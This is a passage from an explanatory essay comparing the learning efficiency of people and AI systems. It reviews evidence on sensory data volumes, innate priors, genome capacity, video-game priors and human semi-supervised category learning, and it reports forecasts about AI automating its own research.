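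That is less convincing for sleep. Wilson and McNaughton reported in 1994 that cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, become active together again during sleep if they were active together while the rat was exploring. A sleeping rat takes in little new experience anyway, so this replay causes it to miss almost none.

Replay and planning are part of how a brain learns, so if they explain much of the gap, people do have a more efficient way of learning. Knoche and Patel would then mainly disagree about how hard it would be to give networks something similar. Knoche expects it to take more computing per example, but no fundamentally new kind of AI.

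### Learning by testing structured hypotheses

A more specific proposal is that people learn by working out how an example could have been produced. Someone who sees an unfamiliar letter can guess which pen strokes made it and then recognise those strokes in someone else's handwriting. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum built a program that does this and described it in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015).

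The researchers collected 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn online by 20 people, and recorded the movements of the pen. The program learned from 30 of the alphabets what strokes usually look like and how they join. In the test, it saw one example of a character from a new alphabet and had to find the same character among 20 characters drawn by someone else.

The program represents a character as a recipe for drawing it, which specifies the number of strokes, their parts and how they connect. When it sees a new character, it searches for recipes that could have produced the image and ranks them with Bayes' rule:

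P(recipe | image) ∝ P(image | recipe) × P(recipe).

The last term is the prior, which favours recipes made from strokes and joins that were common in the earlier alphabets. The other term on the right measures how well the recipe accounts for the image, allowing for differences in size, position and steadiness of hand. The program keeps the five best recipes and uses them to estimate how likely another drawing is to show the same character.

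The program made errors on 3.3% of the tests, compared with 4.5% for people. A standard image-recognition network made errors on 13.5%, and a network designed to compare pairs of images made errors on 8.0%. The program could also draw new examples of a character. When judges tried to distinguish its drawings from people's, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The same researchers reviewed later networks in *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), named after their collection of characters. One of these, the prototypical network, is trained so that the averaging rule described earlier for coatis and numbats works well on its representation. The difference between the program and the networks grew when they had fewer alphabets to learn from:

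| Learner | Error after 30 alphabets | Error after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Program that infers strokes | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |

Networks can beat people on this test if they have more training data. Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati reported an error rate of 1.5% in 2017 for a network trained on additional alphabets and altered copies of the images. The program's advantage is therefore that it needs less experience to become good at learning new characters.

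This is the clearest demonstration that a different way of learning can greatly reduce the need for data, but the comparison favoured the program. Its designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes, and it learned from recordings of pen movements, while the networks were given only finished images. It also relied on experience, and its error rate rose to 11.0% when the researchers disrupted what it had learned from the earlier alphabets about variation. When they allowed it only one stroke per character, the rate was 14.0%. The people in the study had been writing for most of their lives, so their results may also reflect better prior knowledge rather than a better learning method.

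Handwriting is also unusually easy to describe as a process, and nobody has written a comparable description for zebras or securities law. In a November 2025 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Tenenbaum proposes machines that begin with basic models of the world, learn by interacting with it and predict what might happen and why. An MIT group led by Vikash Mansinghka has built a system that works out what someone wants by asking which goals would explain their actions. It succeeded on 98% of the tasks in a competition on the common sense of infants. Tenenbaum calls such systems "very simple first steps". Building them is slow, and his colleague Jacob Andreas is looking for tools to speed it up.

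### Does the gap matter in practice?

In June, Patel thought that companies could make a lot of money without closing the gap. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, but an AI company can afford to train a model this way because the one trained model can do the work in billions of sessions. Patel expected this to work well for common tasks and less well for jobs that often involve unfamiliar problems. He was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. He left open whether AI systems that learn inefficiently could themselves discover a more efficient method.

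By November, Patel had become much more confident that AI systems could do the research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

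The main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel thinks AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does. Much of it consists of persistently testing ideas from neighbouring fields, and a researcher can measure whether a change makes training more efficient without needing a new theory. He also cites signs that AI is already speeding up this research. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

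Patel has changed his forecast, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion published on 24 November, he still describes the speed at which people master unfamiliar video games as one of the key differences between them and current AI. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and thinks the resulting systems will be capable in the general way that people are.

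## The view that people receive more data and feedback than is counted

Patel's figure of 200 million tokens for a person covers only language. Some researchers think people seem to learn from little data mainly because such counts leave out most of what a learner receives. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) suggests three things that might make up for the small number of words children receive: knowledge that evolution built into the brain, sensory input other than language, and conversation that other people adapt to the child.

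### Words

Frank's upper estimate is that a child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and about 200 million by 20. Reading two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year, so a very keen reader might reach 400 million by 20. Children in homes with little talk may hear only 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by five and, without books, about 30 million by 20. Frank points out that these children can still learn a new board game at school.

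Knoche lists open models trained on far more than Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens: DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Companies rarely publish the number of training tokens for their best models, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts it in the tens to hundreds of trillions.

Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens are 100,000 times the keen reader's total and nearly 7 million times that of a five-year-old from a quiet home. Tokens are a little shorter than words, but correcting for this would change the ratios by less than a factor of two. In 2023 Frank estimated the gap at 1,000 to 100,000 times, so it has grown since.

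The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) states that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would take 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words, close to the size of Chinchilla's training set. Forty trillion words would take about three million years.

Frank adds that part of the gap may come from differences in the tests. Researchers usually give language models hard reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help.

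### Sight

Yann LeCun argues that a comparison of words misses nearly all of a child's data. Knoche reproduces a calculation from LeCun's 2024 lecture slides. The two optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, have about 2 million fibres between them. LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes per second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

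A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The four-year-old has therefore received about 57 times as much data as the model.

The estimate of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, per fibre is too high. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig retinas while playing films that imitated eye movements and moving objects. They repeated each film 60 to 100 times. Variation between showings of the same film was noise, and subtracting it from the total variation in a cell's signals left the information about the film. The seven types of cell they studied averaged between 6 and 13 bits per second. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a similar median of 7.5 bits per second from recordings in awake mice.

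Knoche redoes the calculation with 10 bits per second for each of the million fibres from one eye, plus 20% for the second eye, which sees almost the same scene. Over the 200 million seconds that a 12-year-old has been awake, this comes to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. For the text, he uses 40 trillion tokens of about four letters each. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit of new information, so the text contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, a fifteenth of what the 12-year-old has received.

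This ratio favours the child, because Knoche removes the predictable part of the text but leaves much of the predictable part of the visual data. Neighbouring retinal cells send partly the same information, and a child sees the same kitchen every morning. Counting the text at its stored size of 16 bits per token lowers the ratio to about 4 to 1. Knoche concludes only that the two totals are probably within a factor of about ten of each other.

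LeCun now also uses a larger amount of text. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he puts all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. At Knoche's corrected rate, a four-year-old has received nearly as much through the eyes, about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

The answer also depends on where one measures between the eye and behaviour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, while people act and memorise at only about 10. A fast typist, for example, produces ten letters a second at about one bit each. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives low figures for the stages in between. The last column below compares each rate's total over the same 200 million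 seconds with Knoche's 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of text.

| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Child's data compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-sensitive cells of one eye | 1.6 billion | 2,000 to 1 |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's rate | 160 million | 200 to 1 |
| Optic nerves, Knoche's corrected rate | 12 million | 15 to 1 |
| Optic nerve, rate in *The restless brain* | 1 million | about 1 to 1 |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 1 to 80 |
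| Action and deliberate memory | 10 | 1 to 80,000 |

Zheng and Meister think the last row is the relevant one for learning. At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in less than 4 gigabytes in 100 years. But *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains that this rate includes only distinctions that affect the task. Hitting a key harder does not change the text, so it adds nothing to the typist's rate. A measure like this can miss what a person learns but does not use at the time.

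Zheng and Meister reply that such background learning amounts to very little. Kittens raised among vertical stripes see edges within a range of about 40 degrees, instead of the usual 180. A kitten whose brain adapted perfectly would have learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. That is a fair estimate for the angles of edges, but edge angles are among the simplest facts about a scene. Recognising a face requires knowing how its many features fit together, and people seem to learn this in detail from experience. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, cites the finding that people are much worse at recognising faces upside down, probably because they rarely see them that way.

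Patel estimates that the senses supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far fewer than Knoche estimates. A hundred billion would be about 260 tokens for each waking second. Their estimates differ mainly because they treat different amounts of the visual signal as redundant, and nobody has measured that redundancy over a whole childhood.

### People born blind or deaf

Patel and Byrnes object that people who lack a sense are just as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that need that sense. Byrnes recalls that vision supplies over 99% of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together over 99.5%. If the amount of sensory data explained human intelligence, blindness should severely impair it.

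Neither of them cites studies of how blind or deafblind children develop. But if they are right about the outcome, the argument is strong evidence that the 15-to-1 ratio doesn't explain people's efficiency, because a blind child would be learning about as much as a sighted one from a hundredth of the data.

This does not show that people could manage on their 200 million words alone. Even one per cent of Knoche's visual total is 2.4 × 10¹³ bits. At 4 bits per token, that is equivalent to 6 trillion tokens by the age of 12, tens of thousands of times the language a 12-year-old has heard. Knoche also guesses that the other senses together supply about as much data as vision does. If that is right, a blind child loses only about half of the total.

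Blind children can get much of the information that vision provides in other ways. They can learn the shape of a cup by holding it and the layout of a room by walking around it, and they can ask about the rest. They therefore lose far less knowledge than the number of lost bits would suggest. For the same reason, sighted children probably need far less visual data than they get.

Patel's argument about deaf people is weaker. He says those who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. But a deaf child with fluent signing parents is surrounded by language from birth, and may receive nearly as much as a hearing child. Deaf children who have no access to language in their early years often have lasting difficulty with grammar, which suggests early exposure matters. Frank's example of children from quiet homes is better evidence for Patel's point, because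 these children hear about a tenth as many words as others and can still reason about unfamiliar tasks.

Deafblind people may also get more teaching than most. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and began to learn words at six from a teacher who spelled them into her hand throughout the day. A case like hers shows how little sensory data a person can manage with, but it is a poor example of learning from few labels.

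### Naming, correction and other feedback

In *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?*, the programmer and editor Mike Loukides (2016) argues that there is "surprisingly little unsupervised learning" in human life. A toddler may need only half a dozen examples to tell cars from houses, but an adult says which is which, often without noticing that this is teaching. Parents and siblings respond constantly once babies start to babble, and even chess champions have coaches.

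Hernandez-Garcia defines supervision more broadly, to include parents' naming, social cues, the results of a child's own movements, the steadiness of the world from one moment to the next, and natural selection. He also includes a learner's built-in assumptions, and so calls purely unsupervised learning "an illusion". He is right that nothing can learn without assumptions, but a definition this wide makes every learner supervised, so it can't help explain why a child needs fewer labelled pictures than a network.

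Only some of this feedback consists of labels. A parent who points at an animal and says "giraffe" provides a label, as does one who says "No, that's a cow." When a child says "he goed" and the parent replies "Yes, he went", the reply contains the right answer, though the child has to notice the difference. Praise is a reward, and so is the response of adult female zebra finches to young males learning to sing, an example Hernandez-Garcia gives.

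Falling over is a penalty, but it also provides unlabelled data about balance. When a child hears a bark and sees a dog, each sense can help to predict the other, which is a form of self-supervised learning. When a child turns a cup, each view similarly helps to predict the next. These signals make experience much more informative than unrelated photographs, but they do not supply the names of things.

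Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, thinks the remaining labels are too few to matter. One program that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples, and a child would have to ask roughly one question per second for a year to get as many.

The gap is smaller in a comparison with ImageNet. By Frank's upper estimate, a five-year-old has heard 60 million words. If 2% of them named something the child was looking at, the child would have received 1.2 million labels, almost as many as in the ImageNet training set. The 2% is only an illustration, and in a quiet home the same share would give 120,000. Still, labels may not be scarce in childhood as a whole, though they are very unevenly spread. ImageNet has a similar number for each category, while a child hears "cup" every day and "zebra" hardly ever. Labels may therefore contribute more to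 the learning of common words than they seem to, but uncounted labels can't explain how a child learns "zebra" from one picture.

Children may also learn more from labels when they choose them. The psychologist Chen Yu records what toddlers and their parents see by putting cameras and eye trackers on their heads. One of his first findings was that babies often couldn't see what a parent was pointing at. Oppenheimer (2026), in *Baby Geniuses*, describes a more recent study in which parents read a picture book with their toddlers. The children's pointing did more than the parents' to focus attention and narrow down what a word could mean, and children learned words more efficiently when they led.

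A simple case shows how much choosing examples can help. Suppose a boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each label gives the side of the boundary that an example is on. The learner always estimates that the boundary is in the middle of the remaining range.

- If the learner asks about the middle of the remaining range each time, every answer halves the range. After n questions the average error is 1/(4 × 2ⁿ), which is about 0.00024 after ten.
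- If the examples arrive at random, the average error after n labels is 1/(2(n + 2)). Reaching 0.00024 takes about 2,000 labels.

The advantage of choosing what to ask about is probably smaller in real life than in the one-dimensional case, because a toddler can point only at what is in view and real categories have far more dimensions. But a network trained on a fixed set of labelled pictures can't ask about anything. Comparing one label with a thousand treats all labels as equally useful, although some arrive just when the learner needs them.

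The psychologist Caroline Rowland and colleagues build a theory of language learning around this kind of activity. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, children learn faster than AI because of how they learn from information, rather than how much they get. They crawl towards new toys, handle them and point at whatever interests them. This fits Yu's results, but it also brings the argument close to Patel's, since choosing what to learn next is part of learning efficiently.

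Hernandez-Garcia also thinks children benefit from learning broad categories, such as "dog", before particular breeds. Knoche doubts that the order matters much. Children learn most things without anything like a curriculum, and training small language models on easy text first has brought little improvement.

### What players bring to a new game

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) also shows which of people's existing expectations help them most. The researchers recruited 120 new players for each version of a game. The player had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes, but the researchers explained only the controls.

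| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Screen turned on its side | about 3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects shown as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 |
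| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 |
| All the main visual cues masked together | 20 |

Knowing what a key is for matters less than the more general expectations that distinct objects are worth investigating and that similar-looking things behave alike. In the last version, players died 40 times on average, up from 3.3. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay, which suggests that 20 minutes understates the difficulty.

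These visual cues explain only part of the difference between people and programs. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and 6,500 when the pictures gave few clues. A program that learned through curiosity needed about 4 million in both cases, or about 600 times as many as people needed with the less helpful pictures. People still expected, for example, that games have goals and that things fall, so their remaining advantage might come from such expectations or from a better way of learning.

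The program also had a built-in assumption. It took nearly twice as long when similar things looked different, probably because its network applied the same visual filters across the whole screen. Expectations can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess and missed rewards hidden elsewhere, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much.

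*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) takes the opposite approach and gives a machine human-like expectations. Its program, EMPA, is built on the assumptions that a game contains kinds of objects, that fixed rules determine what happens when two kinds touch, and that certain conditions end the game. EMPA uses Bayesian inference to find the rules that best explain its observations. To learn more, it brings together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet observed touching, and it plans by simulating what would happen next.

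The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. They measured efficiency by combining the share of levels a player finished with how few steps the player needed. On 79 games, EMPA's score was between a tenth of and ten times the human score. A standard network trained by reinforcement learning was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game based on *Zelda*, people and EMPA could win every level within 500 steps, while the network took 100,000 steps to win four levels and never won the fifth.

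EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of the pixels on the screen, and the researchers had written its possible rules in the same language as the games. With ten kinds of object, this language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games, but singling out one of them takes only about 125 bits, less than a computer uses to store 16 letters of plain text. A learner whose expectations have already narrowed the possibilities this far can identify the rules from very little play.

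In the comments on Knoche's essay, one reader took this as evidence that people learn efficiently because they have good expectations rather than a special learning method. Another objected that EMPA isn't a neural network trained by gradient descent. EMPA also depended on its methods of exploring and planning. When the researchers replaced its deliberate exploration with largely random actions, it failed badly at games that required a long sequence of steps before any reward. Its results therefore support both explanations and don't show whether people inherit such expectations or learn them in infancy.

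### What a genome can hold

Evolution is one source of inherited expectations. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. For example, spiders hunt as soon as they are born, and young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In his view, training a network from scratch corresponds to both evolution and a lifetime's learning, so comparing it with a child's learning alone is unfair.

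Patel replies that the genome is far too small to contain the equivalent of a trained model. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it is about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters is one of four and so takes 2 bits. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Zador reaches the same conclusion from the brain's wiring. Specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons a connection goes to takes about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

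The genome could still contain rules for building a brain. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a small set of instructions could specify a useful network. The artificial "genome" was a network with about 2,000 adjustable numbers. It took the identities of two units in a larger network and produced the weight, or strength, of the connection between them, so it could generate all 600,000 weights. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network, fitted the genome to its weights and rebuilt the large network from the genome.

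Before any further training, the rebuilt network recognised 94% of handwritten digits, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% for full training. On a harder set of colour photographs, the inherited weights gave the network a better start but did not make it learn any faster from there. A network with weights inherited from training on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that compressed networks also did well on two tasks that require memory.

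The experiment compressed the digit network's weights by a factor of 322, far less than 600,000. It therefore shows that a short description can produce an innate skill, but not that a genome could hold everything a language model learns from text.

The genome, however, can hold about 6 billion bits, more than 400 times the information in all the labels in the ImageNet training set. A tendency to pick out objects, or to expect similar-looking things to have the same name, could take little space and save a child many labelled examples, so evolution would not need to store what a zebra looks like.

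Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings for learning and good objectives (what the brain tries to predict or achieve), while experience determines the connections. Curiosity is one possible objective. Knoche points to Agent57, a program that received extra reward for finding new situations and beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a set of Atari classics. They included *Montezuma's Revenge*, where earlier programs had struggled because rewards are rare. According to Knoche, Byrnes doubts that built-in rewards explain much of how efficiently people learn, and expects most of that efficiency to come from a kind of learning that nobody has yet discovered.

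An inherited architecture or objective could also help people learn skills too recent for evolution to have prepared them for, such as programming. But people would then learn these skills quickly because evolution had given them a more efficient way of learning, which is Patel's view.

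## Do people use unlabelled examples to learn categories?

If people use unlabelled examples to learn categories, two people who see the same labelled examples but different unlabelled ones should draw the boundary between the categories in different places. Zhu, Rogers and colleagues tested this prediction on 22 adults in *Humans Perform Semi-Supervised Classification Too* (2007).

### Moving a boundary without labels

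The participants sorted complex, unfamiliar shapes, so they could not rely on what they already knew. The shapes differed along a single scale, x. In the first 20 trials, each person saw only two shapes, one at x = −1 and one at x = 1, ten times each. After each answer, one of two sounds indicated whether it was correct. The remaining trials had no feedback. Participants first sorted 21 evenly spaced shapes between −1 and 1, which showed where they placed the boundary. They then sorted a long run of other shapes, followed by the same 21 again.

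Most of the long run consisted of 690 shapes whose values of x formed two humps, like the animals A and B in the earlier two-curve example. The humps were centred on −1.43 and 0.57 for 12 people and on −0.57 and 1.43 for the other ten, so the gap between the humps was at about −0.43 for the first group and 0.43 for the second. Everyone saw the same labelled shapes. The researchers also mixed in 63 shapes spread evenly from −2.5 to 2.5, so that both groups saw the same range.

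After the labelled trials alone, the average boundary was at 0.11, close to the midpoint between the two labelled shapes. By the end, it was at −0.10 in the left-shifted group and 0.48 in the right-shifted group. These boundaries were 0.58 apart, about two thirds of the distance between the two gaps. Response times shifted with the boundaries. At first, people took about 600 milliseconds to sort shapes near the labelled ones and about 800 for those in the middle, where they were less sure. By the end, they were slowest for shapes at around −0.1 in the left-shifted group and 0.6 in the right-shifted group.

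The researchers compared these results with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each category as a bell curve. The program starts with curves based on the labelled shapes and estimates how likely each unlabelled shape is to belong to each category. It then uses those probabilities to recalculate the centre, width and relative size of both curves, and repeats the two steps until the curves stop changing. The boundary is the point where both categories are equally likely.

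The model's boundary moved in the same directions as people's. The model also roughly reproduced people's response times, assuming that an answer takes up to 168 milliseconds longer when the model is uncertain. People were less consistent than the model about shapes near the boundary, perhaps because a program stores hundreds of earlier shapes more accurately than people remember them.

A later paper, *What causes category-shifting in human semi-supervised learning*, examines which parts of the curves people adjust once the labels stop. The best-fitting version of the model could adjust all of them. But a simpler habit, trying to use both keys about equally often, could explain some of the movement. It would also shift a participant's boundary towards the gap, even if they had learnt nothing about where the humps were.

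The order of unlabelled examples can matter as well as their distribution. In *Cognitive Models of Test-Item Effects in Human Category Learning* (Zhu, Gibson and colleagues, 2010), 40 students first had ten labelled trials with two shapes, at −2 and 2 on a scale. Half the students then sorted 81 evenly spaced shapes from left to right without feedback, and the other half sorted the same shapes from right to left. Only 4 of the 20 who started from the left put the shape at −0.5 in the right-hand category, compared with 15 of the 20 who started from the right. The majorities of the two groups disagreed on every shape between −1.2 and 0.1.

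The researchers suggest that people treat their own answers as labels, as in the self-training method described earlier. Someone who starts from the left first sees several shapes that clearly belong in the left-hand category. Each answer adds another remembered example to that category, so the next shape seems to belong there too. But the experiment can't rule out that students were just reluctant to switch keys, because each student sorted each shape only once and the two groups reached it from opposite directions.

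### What an unlabelled example is worth

In both experiments, all the labels came first. Outside the laboratory, people encounter labelled and unlabelled examples mixed together. Lake and McClelland (2011), in *Estimating the strength of unlabeled information during semi-supervised learning*, give the example of a man who tastes labelled cheeses at a festival and, days later, eats something at a party that he suspects is Gruyère. They wanted to know how much he learns about Gruyère from this unlabelled cheese, compared with a labelled one.

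Researchers asked 40 people to sort horizontal lines into a short category and a long one. On about a quarter of the trials, people were told whether they were right. Everyone saw the same lines with feedback, but the lines without feedback were shorter for one group and longer for the other. If people learn from unlabelled lines, this should pull the two groups' category boundaries in opposite directions. Near the end, the researchers added nine lines of intermediate length, each shown twice. People who had seen the shorter unlabelled lines called these "long" an average of 14.6 times out of 18, compared with 9.3 in the other group. In a separate experiment with feedback on all the training lines, the averages were 15.0 and 5.9, so labels on the remaining lines would have increased the effect considerably.

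Lake and McClelland then estimated a weight, λ, for each unlabelled line. In their analysis, the centre of a category is

(sum of labelled lengths + λ × sum of unlabelled lengths) ÷ (number labelled + λ × number unlabelled).

If λ is 0, unlabelled lines have no effect, and if it is 1, they count as much as labelled ones. The best estimate of λ was 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1. The same kind of estimate was only about 0.06 for the 2007 experiment with shapes and about 0.2 for the 2010 experiment.

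A weight of 0.06 is enough to explain the shift in 2007, because there were so many unlabelled shapes. Each category had ten labelled trials and about 345 unlabelled shapes, which together count as much as 0.06 × 345 ≈ 21 labelled ones. If the boundary lies halfway between the two weighted centres, it moves by

0.43 × 21 ÷ (10 + 21) ≈ 0.29

in each direction. That would put the two groups' boundaries 0.58 apart, which is what the researchers observed.

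Lake and McClelland suggest that their estimate is so much higher because they mixed labelled and unlabelled examples and because a larger share of their examples had labels. The second reason alone could explain the difference. In their experiment, about 180 unlabelled lines had a total weight of 0.73 × 180 ≈ 131, about 2.2 times that of the 60 labelled lines. In the 2007 experiment, 690 unlabelled shapes had a total weight of about 41, about 2.1 times that of the 20 labelled trials. People may limit the total influence of unlabelled examples, so that each one counts for less when there are more of them. Two experiments are too few to establish this, especially since the uncertainty in λ allows any ratio from 1.2 to 3 in the experiment with lines.

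The high estimate also comes from a very easy task. By the third of five blocks, people were sorting 97% of the lines correctly, so they could nearly always work out the missing label themselves.

### When unlabelled examples don't help

Vandist, De Schryver and Rosseel (2009) found no benefit from unlabelled examples. They used blurred patches of stripes that varied in fineness and tilt, and people had to combine both features to tell the categories apart. One group sorted 800 patches and received feedback on half of them. The other group saw letters in place of the patches that had no feedback. Both groups improved at the same rate, from about 73% correct in the first hundred trials to 93% in the last. The 400 labels may have left little to learn from the unlabelled patches. Lake and McClelland also point out that the unlabelled patches came from the same distribution as the labelled ones,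 so they only added more examples.

Rogers, Kalish and colleagues (2010), in *Semi-supervised learning is observed in a speeded but not an unspeeded 2D…*, gave people far fewer labels. Their students sorted circles, each crossed by a slanting line. Only the circle's size mattered, but most people naturally pay more attention to the line's angle. One group received feedback on 32 circles mixed in with 400 unlabelled ones. Most of the unlabelled circles were clearly large or small, with few near the true boundary. The other group saw the same 32 labelled circles, but in place of the unlabelled ones they saw the word "left" or "right" and pressed the matching button.

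When the students could take as long as they liked, the unlabelled circles made no detectable difference. In the final test, 13 of the 25 students who had seen them met the researchers' standard for learning the rule, as did 12 of the 25 who had not. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 50 new students, who saw each circle for an eighth of a second and had 600 milliseconds to respond. This time, the students who saw unlabelled circles were more accurate overall.

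Rogers and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. A person with plenty of time picks one feature, often the angle, and ignores the other until feedback shows that the choice was wrong. Someone attending only to angles won't notice a gap in the sizes. A person in a hurry can't be so selective and takes in both features. The same explanation would account for the effect found in 2007, since the shapes in that experiment had no separate features to choose between.

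The evidence for this explanation is weak. Under time pressure, 13 of the 25 people with unlabelled circles learnt the rule, as many as before, while the number in the other group fell from 12 to 8. So the unlabelled circles may have helped people cope with the deadline more than they taught them about the boundary. The people who saw them also had 400 extra chances to practise judging circles quickly, which might have helped even if there had been no gap in the sizes.

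People also prefer simple boundaries. In *Humans Learn Using Manifolds, Reluctantly*, Rogers, Kalish and colleagues (2010) tested categories whose unlabelled examples lay along a curve or similar structure, known in machine learning as a manifold. A program can spread a label from neighbour to neighbour along such a structure, even to examples far from the labelled one. The participants strongly preferred a straight boundary based on a single feature. Lake and McClelland report that people did spread the labels along the structure if the researchers highlighted neighbouring examples. People can therefore use this structure, but they seem to need help to notice it, and a child looking at animals does not see similar ones highlighted.

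In *Sparse category labels obstruct generalization of category membership*, McDonnell, Jew and Gureckis (2012) made the labelled and unlabelled items support different ways of organising a category, so that the way people sorted new items would show which information they had used. When labelled items were present, there was little evidence that the unlabelled ones had any influence. This is harder to explain than the result with striped patches, because here the unlabelled items did contain additional information.

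*When unsupervised training benefits category learning* (Bröker, Love and Dayan, 2022) gives the most useful account of these mixed results. In its task, people at first sorted items by an obvious but irrelevant feature, and only feedback drew their attention to the subtler feature that mattered. The researchers stopped the feedback at different stages and let people continue. Practice without feedback could improve performance if people already saw the items in a way that suited the task, and worsen it if they didn't. In a 2024 review, Bröker and other colleagues propose that people without feedback reinforce their own predictions, right or wrong.

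Suppose a learner treats its own guesses as labels and is right with probability q. A hundred unlabelled examples then provide 100q correct labels and 100(1 − q) wrong ones, a surplus of 100(2q − 1) correct labels. For someone who is right 97% of the time, as in the experiment with lines, the surplus is 94. Someone guessing at random between two categories gains nothing, and someone who is right only 30% of the time gets 40 more wrong labels than correct ones. The calculation is rough, because real mistakes are concentrated near the boundary between categories, but it may explain why easy tasks have produced the clearest benefits.

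It also suggests a different role for labels from the one in the two-curve example, where the learner finds the categories first and needs a label only to name them. In the adult experiments, people often need feedback to discover which feature matters before unlabelled examples become useful. In a thesis, Jellinek argues that people evidently combine labelled and unlabelled information, and that researchers should now study how.

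### Names that come too late

Toddlers provide the clearest evidence that the order of labelled and unlabelled examples matters. *Sparse labels, no problems* (LaTourrette and Waxman, 2022) builds on an experiment the same researchers published in 2019. Two-year-olds saw six colourful imaginary creatures, one at a time for three seconds each. The researchers made the creatures by blending two animals in varying proportions, so all six belonged to one category but differed in colour, shape and other details. The toddlers heard a name for some of the creatures, as in "Look at the modi!", and only "Look at that!" for the others.

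The toddlers then saw two new creatures side by side, one from the same category and one from a different category. Toddlers who have formed a category usually look longer at the creature that doesn't belong to it, while those who have not should divide their time about equally. The results depended on how many creatures had names, and on when the names came:

- When all six had the same name, the toddlers formed the category.
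- When only the first two had names, they did as well as with six, and spent 59% of their looking time on the creature from the new category.
- When none had names, they showed no sign of having formed the category.
- When only the last two had names, they failed again.

The second result is what we would expect if people learn categories mostly from unlabelled experience. Naming two creatures worked as well as naming all six, provided that the unnamed ones followed. Naming only the last two was not enough, so the four unnamed creatures must have contributed something when the names came first.

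But the toddlers' failure with late names contradicts the simplest version of that view, in which a child first forms a category and then attaches a name to it. The toddlers saw six creatures and heard two names whether the names came early or late. The learner in the two-curve example would do equally well in either order, since it can use a label to name a hump it has already found. The toddlers apparently hadn't formed a category by the time they heard the late names, which fits their failure when they heard no names at all. The early names seem to have prompted them to look for what the creatures had in common.

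Other experiments support this interpretation. LaTourrette and Waxman review findings that infants of 10 to 14 months form a category more easily when all its members have the same name than when they have different names or none. Giving each object its own name instead helps infants remember the objects as individuals. So a name not only identifies a category but can also affect whether a child treats a set of things as one category.

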